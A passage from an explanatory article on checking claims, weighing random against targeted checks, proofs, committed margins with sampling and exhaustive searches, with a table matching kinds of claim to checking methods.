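| Freivalds' test | 95% | 5 | 77% |
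| Freivalds' test | 99.9% | 5 | 99.5% |

In an ordinary conversation, a person asks about whatever looks suspicious, and nobody knows how likely those questions are to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count these questions as evidence unless the person mixes them with random checks at a rate fixed in advance. If half the checks are random, the organiser needs about twice as many passes as when every check is random.

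The figures for a person's reliability are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second language model as the questioner and no human participants. Answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than other answers for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Choosing between proof, a margin and a failed search

If the property is formal and the cases are few enough, a program should check them all. If there are too many, a proof is worth trying next if the stakes justify the cost. Suppose a claim still has a 5% chance of being false after a failed search, and acting on a false claim would cost \$1 million. It is then worth spending up to \$50,000 to remove the doubt, including the cost of having someone check the formal statement.

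If the property depends on judgement, the user should ask whether a weaker claim with a margin would be enough. For example, someone who needs 90% of contracts to comply can ask the proposer to commit to 96% and test that claim with a sample. If even one exception would be unacceptable, the user must either judge every case or rely on a search that may have missed an exception.

| Claim | What to do |
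|---|---|
| This program sorts every list | Prove it, and have someone else read the theorem |
| No two sessions in this schedule clash | Run a script over every pair |
| At least 90% of the chatbot's answers are correct | Ask for committed labels with a margin, then sample |
| All 1,000 contracts treat customers fairly | Read them all, or accept a weaker claim |
| This model never gives instructions for making a weapon | Report the failed search, with its detection rate and the regions it didn't cover |

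Some claims have both formal and informal parts. For "Every contract is signed and fair", a script may be able to check whether every contract is signed, but deciding whether each one is fair takes judgment. Checking the parts separately lets the user be sure of the first, leaving only the second in doubt.
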